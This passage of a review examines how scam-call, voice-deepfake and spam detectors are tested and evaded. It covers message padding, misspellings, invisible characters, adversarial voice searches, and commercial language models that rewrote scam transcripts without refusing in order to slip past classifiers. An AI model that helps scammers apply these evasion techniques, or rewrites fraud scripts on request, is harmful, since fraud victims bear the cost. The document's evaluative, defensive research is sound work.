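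Google commissioned two more studies from Leviathan Security Group in 2025, both run on T-Mobile. *2025 Mobile Platform Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025) compared the Pixel 9 Pro, iPhone 16 Pro, Samsung Galaxy S24+ and Xiaomi 14 Ultra over 30 days. *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025) covered four newer phones over about a month: the iPhone 17 Pro, Pixel 10 Pro, Motorola Razr+ 2025 and Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 7.

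Google published the October scores in a blog post, *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek, 2025). The Pixel scored 31 out of 33, the Razr+ and the Z Fold 29 each, and the iPhone 23.25. The post says the 33 are "security features assessed", so the Pixel got credit for nearly all the features on the list, but its score doesn't measure how many scams it would stop. The quarter point in the iPhone's score shows that features could earn partial credit, which requires someone to judge how much each is worth.

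A feature score can help a buyer, since a phone without a call-warning feature can't warn during a call. But a phone with the feature gets credit even if the warnings rarely appear, and the choice of features affects the ranking. Neither Farafonova and colleagues nor Leviathan's online summary of the October study gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

It is also unclear how strictly the October study kept to default settings. Google says that the evaluation covered free features "enabled by default", and that Leviathan named scam detection as one of Android's main advantages. Scam Detection is off by default for calls, so if call warnings counted toward Android's score, the score included a protection that many users never switch on.

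The same post reports a survey by Google and the polling company YouGov of 5,100 smartphone users in the US, India and Brazil. Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. This result concerns scams rather than features, but people who buy different phones may also attract different amounts of spam, and they can only report scams they recognised. The post gives the ratio without the underlying percentages, so readers can't tell what share of each group reported none.

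### Omdia's scorecard

The research company Omdia produces an annual scorecard that combines a consumer survey with hands-on security tests by the security company Pen Test Partners. West and Hennessy (2025) reported the results for six phones in *Mobile Device Security Scorecard*. For scam and phishing protection, the Pixel 10 Pro, Motorola Moto Edge 60 Pro and OnePlus 13 each scored 75%, the Samsung Galaxy S25 scored 50%, and the iPhone 17 Pro Max and Xiaomi 15 each scored 25%.

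The testers tried phishing by email, SMS, third-party messaging apps and voice calls, at two levels of difficulty. Basic attempts used known malicious links or content from senders with a history of spam, while advanced attempts used newly written content and links with no history of spam. The Pixel, Motorola, OnePlus and Xiaomi phones, which all used Google's messaging, phone and email apps, caught every basic attempt. The iPhone did not flag even the basic texts and emails. Every phone let the newly written texts and emails from unknown senders through without a warning.

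This result, the most useful in the scorecard, suggests that the phones relied heavily on recognising senders, links or content that someone had already reported. A scammer with a new number and link would have had an advantage without even trying to learn how the detector worked. Every phone's browser had some check for dangerous websites, which might still have protected a user who tapped a link. But those checks also work best against known sites, and a scam that asks the victim to call a number doesn't involve the browser.

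The percentage scores hide this finding. The Xiaomi matched the Pixel in the phishing tests but scored 50 points lower because it had no protection against screen-sharing scams. The Samsung lost points because it didn't clearly show that the screen was being recorded. The Xiaomi and the iPhone both received 25%, although only one of them caught the basic messages. The test descriptions are therefore a better guide than the category score to which phone filters scam texts best.

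West and Hennessy do not say how many messages or calls the testers sent, how often they repeated them, or whether they included legitimate ones. "Every phone failed" could describe a handful of custom messages or several hundred. If the testers included no legitimate messages, the test can't show whether the phones that caught the basic attempts also flagged legitimate messages. But the weakness to new messages seems to persist. No phone in the previous year's scorecard caught all the phishing texts, calls and emails either, according to Security World Market's *Phishing attacks are top smartphone security concern*.

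The 2025 scorecard doesn't name a sponsor, and who paid for it is unknown. Google's Pixel won for the fifth year in a row, and Google hosts a copy of the report. Omdia keeps an earlier edition, *Mobile Device Security Buyers' Scorecard* (2022), in a website folder for commissioned research, which hints that a client paid for that edition but doesn't identify the client.

### Staged calls to Pixel's Scam Detection

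The technology website Android Authority ran a much smaller test of Google's call warnings while the feature was still in beta. In *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature*, one writer switched the feature on and a colleague called him pretending to be a scammer.

At first, the feature didn't run. It stayed off when someone outside the writer's contacts called from an ordinary number or an internet phone number, and came on only when the caller hid the number. The phone showed an icon when the detector was active, so the writer could distinguish calls where it wasn't running from calls where it ran but gave no warning, which would otherwise both have looked like misses.

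The colleague then acted out three scams: a call from a bank, a prize that required a payment, and a request to transfer money abroad. None produced a warning, even when the writer read out his Social Security number. Google then supplied a script that it expected to trigger the warning, and the script worked on one of two attempts. On the other, the phone cut off part of the caller's speech, and the detector apparently missed the request.

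Google told the site that it preferred to warn only when a scam was nearly certain, because frequent false alarms would teach users to ignore the warnings. It also suggested that the colleague had not played the scammer realistically enough. Both explanations are plausible, and a colleague improvising a scam may well leave out things that real scammers say. But the second is hard to check without playing recordings of real scams to the phone.

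Google's own script showed only that the microphone, model and alert could work together on a call, not how often the detector would catch scams that Google had not chosen. A tester can use a vendor's script to check the equipment before starting, then leave those calls out of the detection rate. The five staged calls are too few for a useful rate in any case. The feature has also since left beta and become available in more countries.

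### Honeypots and test calls on the network

Carriers and their suppliers also need to test the detectors inside the network that block or label calls. One common method uses honeypots, phone numbers kept only to receive unwanted calls. Since nobody has a good reason to call these numbers, a tester can treat nearly every call as unwanted and count how many the detector flagged. Leviathan's shared number worked similarly, except that its previous owner still received calls on it.

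Honeypots capture real attacks, including the callers' phone numbers and call volumes. They can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, because almost none of the traffic is legitimate. They can also collect data slowly. An earlier project with eight mobile SIM cards collected only about 600 calls in seven months.

A larger study, *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024), shows how much the choice of honeypot affects the result. The researchers analysed about 3 million voice calls, along with consumer complaints and enforcement records. They converted each recording into a list of numbers representing its sound, then grouped similar recordings to find calls that played the same message. This let them compare campaigns across sources even when the callers had changed their phone numbers.

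Two large honeypots each received many calls, but those calls overlapped little. Earlier research had estimated that blocklists, which are lists of numbers to reject, could stop up to 55% of unwanted calls. Prasad and colleagues found that such estimates still held within a single source, but that a blocklist built from one source almost completely failed on another. A company that builds its blocklist from a honeypot and tests it on the same one will therefore get a better result than its customers are likely to see.

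Honeypots can also miss what a call is about. Some robocalls are interactive, so what comes next depends on how the person responds. If a honeypot answers but never replies, it may record only the opening. The researchers found that a honeypot that responded to callers captured up to 60% more call audio and nearly ten times as many callback numbers, which victims are told to ring. They compare interactive calls to cloaking by phishing websites, and expect generative AI to make such calls more common.

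When a honeypot fails to get an interactive call as far as the scam, a detector that uses only the caller's number and calling pattern can still classify the call, but one that analyses the conversation can't. If the tester discards silent or very short recordings, as researchers usually do to remove empty calls, the test may lose some interactive scams. The remaining calls would then mostly be ones that play their whole message to anybody, which are probably the easiest to recognise.

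TNS, a company that supplies call analytics to carriers, has proposed red team calls as an alternative. In an announcement, TNS (2025) argued that scammers were getting better at avoiding honeypots and that regulators were taking more interest in testing. It said a conference talk in September 2025 would present the results of its trials, including success rates against different types of scam. Neither the announcement nor the SIP Forum listing for the talk includes those rates. The results appear to be unpublished, so the public can't yet tell how well the carriers' detectors did or whether red team calls found failures that honeypots had missed. The figures are also needed because TNS sells the kind of system it proposes to test.

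A red team knows which of its calls are scams and can place matched legitimate ones, so it can measure both detection and false alarms. It can call the same phone through different carriers, or keep the script fixed while changing the number. A person at the receiving end can answer questions and keep the conversation going until the caller asks for money, which a passive honeypot can't do. A red team could place 600 calls in days rather than months.

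Red-team testing can't easily reproduce the mix of scams that customers receive. If half the red team's scripts involve fake banks but most real scams involve fake deliveries, the overall detection rate will be wrong for the network even if every call is realistic. Honeypot recordings can help by showing which scams are common, and the red team can then act out those scams with someone answering. How much weight to give each type of scam will still be uncertain, because two large honeypots had little in common.

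Call volume is harder to imitate. A network detector may flag a campaign because one number suddenly calls thousands of people, whereas a red team might place twenty calls to phones it controls. If those twenty calls get through, the detector may have missed the scam, or the campaign may have been too small to trigger it. A cooperating carrier can simulate the larger volume in its records, but the test then no longer quite reproduces what a scammer would encounter on the live network.

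## Changing the words and voice of a scam call

A test call that triggers no warning, like most of Android Authority's staged calls, doesn't show which part of the detector failed. The phone may have missed some of the caller's speech, or the model may have received all of it and not flagged it as suspicious. Researchers therefore attack the parts separately, usually in a laboratory. Some rewrite what the scammer says and count how often a text classifier misses it. Others attack a different kind of detector, which checks only whether a voice is synthetic.

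### From audio to warning

A typical scam-call detector captures the audio, transcribes it, scores the transcript repeatedly as the call goes on, and warns the user when the score passes a threshold. Some systems skip the transcript and score the audio directly.

An attacker can interfere at each step. Noise and unclear speech cause transcription errors. Different wording or a long stretch of harmless talk before the request can lower the score. If a warning appears anyway, the scammer, still on the line, can explain it away.

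Ordinary transcription errors seem to do little harm. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested a general-purpose language model on 100 Turkish calls. Given uncorrected transcripts, the model caught 98% of the scams without a false alarm. With transcripts corrected by a native speaker, it caught 100%, a difference too small to matter in a sample of this size. Nobody in this test was trying to confuse the transcription, so the result may not hold for callers who do.

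Given the audio itself, the model still caught 98% of the scam calls, but its precision fell to 94%. The paper attributes the weaker result mainly to the model's content filter, which refused to process some calls containing profanity, intimidation or police impersonation. This explanation fits the figures poorly, since refusing a scam call should lower the detection rate rather than the precision. The refusals are still a weakness, because scammers use all three. If a detector treats a refusal as "no scam found", the most threatening callers get through. A tester should count refusals separately and check what the phone does after one.

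### Warning before the victim pays

A detector has failed if its warning arrives after the victim has paid, even if the warning is correct. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 scam calls before they end, with 60 flagged before the caller asks for money, 10 between the request and the payment, and 20 after the payment. A test on complete recordings would give a detection rate of 90%, but at most 70 victims would get a warning in time.

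Waiting gives the detector more evidence but delays the warning, so operators have to trade accuracy against speed, as *One Size Fits All?* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work on live warnings. The laboratory system in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* gives its first score after 10 seconds of audio and updates it every 2 seconds. The researchers measured how well it separated scams from legitimate calls as it heard more of each one. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scam call scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

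| Audio heard | AUC, incremental system | AUC, comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| 20 seconds | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| 40 seconds | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| 60 seconds | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The comparison model processes the whole call so far at once, rather than in short overlapping windows, and it did slightly better at every point. The windows make frequent updates convenient but don't lead to earlier detection.

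An AUC of 0.95 after ten seconds is surprisingly high, since many real calls have barely got past the greeting by then. The test calls were scripted dialogues read by synthetic voices, and they contained clues that real calls may not. A simple model that used only the length of each call reached an AUC of 0.86. On a larger collection of Mandarin calls, the incremental system classified only 71% correctly.

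A system with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, the system missed 3.3% of scams and flagged 3.3% of legitimate calls. If 1% of calls were scams, only about 23% of its warnings would be correct.

The researchers couldn't measure the delay between the first sign of fraud and the warning, because their data had labels only for whole calls. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) provides labels for each of the scammers' 35,340 utterances in 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls. Two language models classified the utterances by purpose, such as building trust, applying pressure, asking for personal information or asking for money. At each turn, a detector must forecast whether the scammer will ask for personal information or money within the next one, three or five turns.

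Requests for money were hard to forecast because they were rare, coming on the next turn in only about 2% of cases. Forecasts were scored by average precision, which summarises what share of alerts are correct across all possible thresholds. Guessing would score 0.02. A model trained on the text of these calls scored 0.58, while a general-purpose language model without this training scored only 0.07.

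Lee and colleagues also tested whether the purpose labels helped. A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained on the task had an average precision of 0.51 without labels and 0.67 with perfect ones. But a phone would have to work out the labels itself, and when another classifier supplied them, average precision fell to 0.30. The benchmark also assumes that an earlier detector has already identified the call as a scam, so its figures exclude false alarms on legitimate calls.

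In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) started instead from 177,989 reports that people had submitted to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. They used language models to find the reports that described a back-and-forth conversation and break them into turns. This left 11,573 scams in 20 categories, including romance, investment and employment. The conversations are not transcripts, but are reconstructed from what victims wrote down.

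At each turn, a model estimates whether the scammer is about to make the final demand, such as for payment. BERT, a small language model trained on part of the data, had an AUC of 0.834. Four much larger models without this training scored between 0.633 and 0.699. All four did worse than a baseline that only counted the turns so far, which scored 0.776.

Sun and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that it raised an alert on 10% of the turns that were not yet close to the demand. The first alert came between 1.33 and 2.03 turns before the demand, depending on the model. Counting turns alone gave a first alert 1.76 turns before it, earlier than BERT's 1.50. The earliest alerts came from Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the lowest AUC of all. Early alerts are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict where a conversation is heading, and testers who report warning times should include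 a turn counter for comparison.

These leads are also hard to convert into time, since two turns might be ten seconds of a phone call or several days of a romance scam. All the conversations were scams, so the 10% measures alerts that came too soon, and the false alarm rate on legitimate conversations is unknown.

### Rewriting the script

None of these timing tests involved an attacker who changed the words to avoid detection. Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Like a Phisher*, tested that attack on transcripts of Korean phone calls. They trained ten classifiers on part of a collection of 609 real scam calls and 609 everyday conversations. The classifiers were standard laboratory models that score a transcript by the words it contains, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection. Each classified between 95.1% and 99.6% of the 244 test transcripts correctly.

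The researchers then asked four commercial language models to rewrite the scammer's speech by rephrasing the parts that revealed the scam and adding harmless, friendly talk around them. None of the models refused. The attacker in this test needed no access to the classifiers and got no feedback from them, and so made only one attempt per transcript.

In a first comparison on a sample of the scam transcripts, the classifiers' average accuracy fell by 33.8 percentage points with Qwen2.5, 16.2 with GPT-4o, 7.2 with Gemini 2.0 and 3.4 with GPT-4o mini. (Li and colleagues give the sample size as 100, but the published percentages only work out for 146.)

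To check whether the rewritten calls kept their meaning, Li and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares two texts by how similar their words are in context. Qwen2.5's versions mostly scored around 0.65, with some as low as 0.45, and they often drifted off topic. Some of its apparent success therefore came from transcripts that were no longer scams. GPT-4o's versions scored between 0.72 and 0.75, so the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite all 609 scam transcripts. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 81.4%. The table shows four of the ten classifiers.

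| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test set | Rewritten scams caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Linear support vector classifier | 99.6% | 78.0% |
| Logistic regression | 99.2% | 76.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 95.5% | 64.5% |

The classifier that was most accurate on the original test lost more than 21 points, while the random forest lost less than 3. The original scores were all high, so nobody could have predicted this difference from them.

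The first column covers both scam and legitimate transcripts, and the second covers only scams, so the difference between them isn't an evasion rate. If the classifiers had caught nearly all the original scams, the evasion rate would be close to the share of rewritten scams they missed, which was about 19% on average, 4% for the random forest and 35% for gradient boosting. Evasion rates could be higher for unfamiliar scams, because the classifiers had trained on most of the 609 originals, and the parts left unchanged may have helped them detect the rewritten versions.

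On the other hand, an unknown number of these evasions would fail on a real victim. BERTScore measures similarity, and a transcript can stay similar while losing the one sentence that tells the victim what to do. The example that Li and colleagues print as evidence of preserved meaning turns a confused account of a bank fraud case into a friendly chat about other people's account problems, and removes most of the pressure on the listener. The calls existed only as text, and no person judged whether the rewritten versions would still persuade anyone. A real scammer would also have to keep to the new script while someone interrupts and asks questions.

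The choice of legitimate transcripts probably made the attack easier too. A classifier that only has to tell bank fraud from everyday conversation can do well by relying on financial words, so adding everyday conversation is an obvious way to fool it. If the training data had included genuine calls from banks, the classifiers would have needed to use other features.

The most certain result is the cost of the attack. Each transcript took GPT-4o about 8.6 seconds and cost $0.00685, so rewriting all 609 took roughly an hour and a half and a little over $4. At that price, a scammer could produce dozens of versions of every script and test them on a phone. The experiment is evidence that simple word-based classifiers are easy and cheap to weaken, but it doesn't show how a product such as Google's Scam Detection would respond.

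### Scripted calls and recorded ones

Much of this research relies on synthetic calls. The Mandarin calls mentioned above come from *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025), a collection of 28,511 pairs of speech and text. Some were made by transcribing real recordings and having synthetic voices read them out, to protect the speakers' privacy. Language models produced others by writing variations and acting out further scams with each other.

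Invented calls can differ from real ones in ways that affect a test of timing. In the synthetic calls that Lee and colleagues labelled, the scammer speaks an average of 6.3 times. About 86% of the calls reach a request for personal information, but 6% reach a request for money. By contrast, *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023), which used recordings of people who deliberately keep scammers talking, found that the scammers greeted the target, explained a problem, gave instructions, and finally tried to get money. This sequence held for every type of scam studied except reward scams, probably because there was too little data on them.

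The greetings in these recordings differed so much between types of scam that a few utterances were enough to identify the type, which makes early detection on real calls more plausible. But the greeting is among the easiest parts of a script to change, so a detector that depends on it may do well on old recordings and poorly against scammers who notice this and change their greeting.

Even real recordings are biased when they come from people who bait scammers. Baiters may change the subject when the caller asks for money, so their recordings can't show how long a genuine victim would have taken to pay. Police recordings avoid this problem, and *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) used 14,030 real voice-phishing conversations from the Korean National Police Agency.

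Tests also need carefully chosen legitimate calls. The Korean project added dialogues that reflect genuine police calls to citizens, because a detector trained only on fake officers may flag real ones. For a similar reason, Sim and Kim (2025), in *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision*, wrote harmless transcripts containing the vocabulary of voice phishing. Attackers who rewrite a scam to sound like an ordinary service call are aiming for this overlap between scams and legitimate calls, so a test without legitimate calls that resemble scams can make a detector look much harder to evade than it is.

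### Detecting synthetic voices

Detecting synthetic voices is different from detecting scams, because a scammer doesn't need a synthetic voice. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) notes that voice phishing has traditionally depended on human callers, and *FEND* (2026) reports that robocalls mostly play recordings of human speech.

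A synthetic voice also doesn't make a call fraudulent. *FEND* describes a business whose AI system phones people for legitimate purposes. In a random sample of 1,000 of its calls, another AI system answered 69, and *FEND* predicts that this share will grow as phone makers add assistants that screen calls. Hiya, a company that sells call protection, reports AI-generated audio in about one in four of the calls it reviewed from its US honeypots, but that figure can't show how common synthetic voices are in ordinary traffic. Hiya also found that the calls with AI-generated audio were more likely to be fraudulent than the others.

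A synthetic-voice detector can at most contribute one signal for identifying scam calls. As an invented example, suppose 1% of a million calls are scams, and a quarter of the scams and 2% of the legitimate calls use synthetic voices. A perfect voice detector would flag 2,500 scams and 19,800 legitimate calls, so it would miss three-quarters of the scams, and only 11% of its flags would be on scams. It is more useful when the caller claims to be someone who would speak in their own voice, such as a relative or a company director.

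#### Searching for speech that passes as human

Voice detectors can be much weaker than their benchmark results suggest. *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) attacked eight open-source voice detectors by changing only the speech generator's input. A language model writes a short text, the generator speaks it, and the detector scores how human it sounds. The language model then uses this score and its earlier successes and failures to write another text. It also gets a reminder to try something different if the new audio is too similar to earlier audio. The attack needs no access to the internals of any of the models.

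For each combination of detector and generator, the researchers produced 500 clips and repeated the search five times. They compared the results with unguided clips, whose texts the language model wrote without seeing any scores. The table gives miss rates for three detectors trained on ASVspoof5, a public benchmark. The miss rate is the share of synthetic clips that the detector accepted as human. The search column shows results for the more successful of two versions of the attack.

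| Detector | Speech generator | Benchmark clips missed | Unguided clips missed | Clips missed after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-ConstantQ | VITS | 0.4% | 16.9% | 81.3% |
| ViT-ConstantQ | xTTS-v2 | under 0.1% | 53.8% | 93.8% |
| ViT-MFCC | xTTS-v2 | 2.1% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| AST | xTTS-v2 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The search worked very well against ViT-ConstantQ, even with VITS, a generator whose speech the detector had been trained on. In the ViT-MFCC row, nearly all the damage came from using fresh clips instead of the benchmark's own, and the search added only about five points. An evaluator who compared the search only with the benchmark would have credited the attack with exposing a weakness that anyone could have found by generating new speech. AST's results hardly changed with VITS, but it missed nearly everything from a third generator, Kokoro-82M, with or without the search.

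Clips that fooled one detector usually fooled others more often than unguided clips did. A scammer rarely gets a numerical score from a deployed detector, but could run the search on an open-source detector and then try the resulting clips on the deployed one.

Dehdashtian and colleagues then retrained two other detectors on clips from the search and tested them on new, unguided VITS speech. They label the results as accuracy, but the numbers must be miss rates, since the text describes their fall as an improvement.

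| Detector | Miss rate before retraining | After retraining on unguided clips | After retraining on clips from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNetLite | 49.6% | 29.6% | 8.2% |
| AASIST | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The clips from the search were clearly better for training. But the researchers did not run the search again on the retrained detectors, so an attacker who starts over might still find many clips that they miss. The researchers also don't report a false alarm rate after retraining, which makes the lower miss rates hard to interpret.

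The clips were not scam calls either. The successful texts printed in the paper are small talk about dinner plans, sunsets and ants in the kitchen. A scammer needs the voice to get past the detector while asking for a bank code, but the search didn't require the texts to make such a request. The researchers also left tests of commercial detectors for future work.

#### Changing the sound of a recording

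In *Proteus*, Müller, TB and Ahmed (2026) tested the deployed voice detector of their own company, Resemble AI. Their program takes a recording and applies chains of everyday audio changes, such as background noise, echo, compression and the effects of an internet phone line. It tries the changes one at a time, keeps those that move the detector's score the most, and adds further changes to them. Trying every chain of three changes instead would take more than a million attempts per recording.

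The program tested 17,405 candidate chains. It first discarded the 72% that made the words hard to recognise or the speaker sound like someone else, leaving 4,847. This filter is a better validity check than a similarity score for text, because a call that nobody can understand is useless to a scammer. But it doesn't test whether a listener would find the call normal.

The 100 chains with the largest effects all made genuine speech look synthetic. The strongest raised a genuine recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues found no reliable way to make synthetic speech pass as genuine, which is what a scammer with a cloned voice would want. Combinations were important. In one chain, an automatic volume adjustment moved the score by only 0.13, but the compression applied after it added another 0.51.

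Resemble AI calls this "the right failure mode for a security detector", arguing that a missed fake is worse than a false alarm. That is true of a single call, but phone networks compress every call and very few calls are fake, so even rare errors of this kind would make most flags wrong. Someone could also process a genuine recording so that the detector flags it as fake, then use that result to discredit the recording.

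The company adds the recordings that caused errors to the detector's training data, retrains it, and runs the search again to check that the errors are fixed and look for new weaknesses. The FoeGlass experiment did not include this step. But Müller and colleagues don't publish the miss rate or false alarm rate from before or after retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much the procedure improves the detector.

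Other tests did get fakes past detectors. In Resemble AI's *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, researchers played synthetic speech aloud and recorded it again. The error rate of the best laboratory detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%, almost entirely because it accepted more fakes. Retraining it with data on how rooms alter sound lowered the error rate only to 11.0%. *DeePen* tested both production systems and academic models without access to their internals, and simple changes such as stretching the audio or adding an echo reliably fooled all of them. Retraining removed only some of these weaknesses. Müller and colleagues' failure to get fakes past one detector is therefore encouraging for that detector, under the changes they tried, but is poor evidence about voice detectors in general.

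## Changing spam and phishing messages to pass filters

Unlike a scam caller, the sender of an email or text finishes the message before anyone responds, so an attacker can prepare hundreds of versions and send only the ones that pass the filter. Some of the changes are decades old, such as padding a message with harmless words or misspelling suspicious ones. Attackers can now also ask a language model to rewrite the whole message.

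### Adding harmless words

Many spam filters give each word a weight and add the weights up. In a naive Bayes filter, a common design, the weight depends on how often the word appears in each kind of mail:

weight = ln(share of spam containing the word / share of legitimate mail containing the word)

A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and words occur independently of one another, the sum of a message's word weights is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam.

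Suppose a filter flags messages that score 3 or more, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. The shares below are invented.

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 8% | 0.4% | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| claim | 6% | 1.2% | +1.6 | 4.6 |
| click | 10% | 4% | +0.9 | 5.5 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| Thursday | 0.5% | 2% | −1.4 | 2.5 |
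| attached | 2% | 5% | −0.9 | 1.6 |

A message with only the first three words scores 5.5, or odds of 250 to 1, and the filter flags it. If the spammer adds the other three, the score falls to 1.6, or odds of 5 to 1, and the message passes. The offer hasn't changed, so the evasion is probably valid. The filter cannot detect that the added words are unrelated to the offer, and the spammer can put them at the bottom, where few people will read them.

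Wittel and Wu tested padding spam with common words in 2004 and found that such tricks often worked against only one filter. Lowd and Meek studied the method more systematically in a second 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, testing two kinds of laboratory filter on Hotmail data. They compared passive attacks, in which the spammer chooses words without feedback, with active attacks, in which the spammer sends test messages to learn which words help. A fairly small number of easily found words could get about half of the blocked spam past the filters, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025).

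One defence is to divide each email into segments and judge them separately, so that harmless words in one segment can't cancel out the evidence in another. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite two studies in which these filters withstood good-word attacks better than ordinary filters did.

#### Magic words against language-model filters

A filter built on a language model uses word order and context, so adding unrelated words to spam might affect it less. Tang and Li (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, using laboratory filters built from two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. They first attacked a simple word-weight classifier and noted which words did most to make spam look legitimate. They kept only the "magic words", those that never appeared in spam, which left 11 for a collection of emails from the energy company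 Enron. They then added these words to spam, either as a plain list or in a sentence, and ran it through the language-model filters. Those filters played no part in choosing the words, so the attack relied entirely on transfer from the simpler classifier.

The table shows the share of Enron spam that each filter missed.

| Where the text was added | GPT-2, word list | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, word list | BERT, sentence |
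|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| At the start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 23.2% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| At the end | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the way language models use early text to interpret what follows. The filters' length limit may be a simpler explanation. Both filters cut every message off after 32 tokens, which are words or word fragments. The magic words were mostly rare names, which take several tokens each, so at the start of a message they could have filled most or all of the limit and left the filter little or no spam to judge. Text added at the end of a message longer than 32 tokens would have been cut off and had no effect. Repeating the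 test with a longer limit would show how much of the 100% comes from the models and how much from the cut-off.

The result still matters to anyone who runs a filter with a short limit, because padding the start of a message would defeat it. But recipients would see the padding too, and Tang and Li point out that people who open an email and find irrelevant or meaningless text will probably delete it. They did not test whether anyone would read on.

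The same paper shows that a filter that has never seen a certain kind of spam can fail as badly as one under attack. When Tang and Li trained GPT-2 on emails from a linguistics mailing list instead of Enron's, it missed 32.2% of the Enron spam without any attack, about the same as the effect of adding magic words after the first sentence.

Hotoğlu and colleagues made a change closer to ordinary writing by adding a sentence from legitimate mail to each spam email. They tested six laboratory filters on Enron data. The accuracy of a transformer, the type of model that underlies both BERT and GPT-2, fell only from 97.2% to 96.3%. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell from 97.3% to 92.2%. These figures understate the effect on spam because the legitimate half of the test emails stayed the same. DistilBERT's 5-point drop means that about 10 more spam emails in every 100 got through.

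### Misspelt words and invisible characters

A spammer can hide the evidence that a message is spam instead of adding evidence that it is legitimate. If a filter has a weight for "prize" but has never seen "prizze", the misspelling removes 3 points from the score in the example above, and a human reader hardly notices it.

Hotoğlu and colleagues found that inserting random letters into the most suspicious words reduced detectors' accuracy much more than replacing those words with synonyms. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 63.7% with inserted letters but only to 93.8% with synonyms. One reason is that many of the suspicious words had no synonym, so those emails changed little. The researchers also altered words in the legitimate emails, which no spammer can do, so the drop in accuracy can't be converted into an evasion rate.

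Larger language models seem to cope with misspellings much better. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested this in the laboratory by using the models to filter text messages. The researchers altered the words most typical of spam in 300 spam texts. The visible changes were an extra space, a deleted, inserted or swapped letter, a look-alike character such as a zero for an "o", or a different word. The invisible changes used unprintable characters, identical-looking letters from other alphabets, and codes that display text in a different order from how it is stored. For the visible changes, the researchers altered at most one character per word unless they replaced the whole word, and they left links and phone numbers alone, so most of the altered messages should still have worked as spam.

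The table shows results for four models in the zero-shot setting, meaning they received instructions but no examples or extra training. The false alarm rates come from a separate test on 5,000 legitimate texts.

| Model | False alarm rate | Unaltered spam caught | Altered spam caught, lowest to highest by attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 52.6% | 96.9% | 94.9–98.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 16.8% | 95.9% | 95.9–99.5% |
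| DeepSeek 236B | 0.8% | 89.3% | 81.6–94.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 98.7% | 98.7–99.7% |

No type of attack lowered GPT-4's detection rate. DeepSeek was the weakest model and did especially badly with unprintable characters and reordered text. Salman and Basta suggest that its training data contained too few examples of such attacks, but they didn't test that explanation.

Before fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled texts, LLaMA-2 flagged more than half of all legitimate texts, so it would catch most altered spam whatever the alteration. The attack set contained no legitimate messages and so couldn't reveal this problem. Fine-tuning cut LLaMA-2's false alarm rate to 0.04%, and the model still caught 97.2–98.9% of the altered spam, which over-flagging can't explain. Fine-tuned Mixtral had a false alarm rate of 1% and caught 97.4–100%, including every message altered with extra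 spaces, inserted, deleted or swapped letters, or substituted words.

GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the 300 spam texts before they were altered, but only 85.7% of the 5,000 texts from which the researchers had randomly drawn them. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the instructions to the model. The comparison between altered and unaltered texts may still be fair, but an operator shouldn't expect GPT-4 to catch 99% of spam.

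Older filters did far worse. Salman and Basta cite earlier work in which the same kinds of alteration cut the accuracy of conventional classifiers by more than 40%, with extra spaces and swapped letters lowering it the most. However, the attacks in *SpaLLM-Guard* were all fixed in advance, and none were based on which earlier altered messages a model had missed.

Spam can also get past a filter undisguised, just because it is new. For a filter that nobody has updated, this is a bigger problem than misspelling. Salman and Basta trained several models on a well-known collection of texts released more than a decade ago, then tested them on spam that people had reported between 2020 and 2023. A support vector machine, a standard word-based classifier, caught 98% of the old spam but only 7.2% of the new. Mixtral, fine-tuned on the same collection, caught 81.1% of the new spam. Adding five recent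 spam messages to its instructions raised this to 92.8%.

### Rewriting by language models

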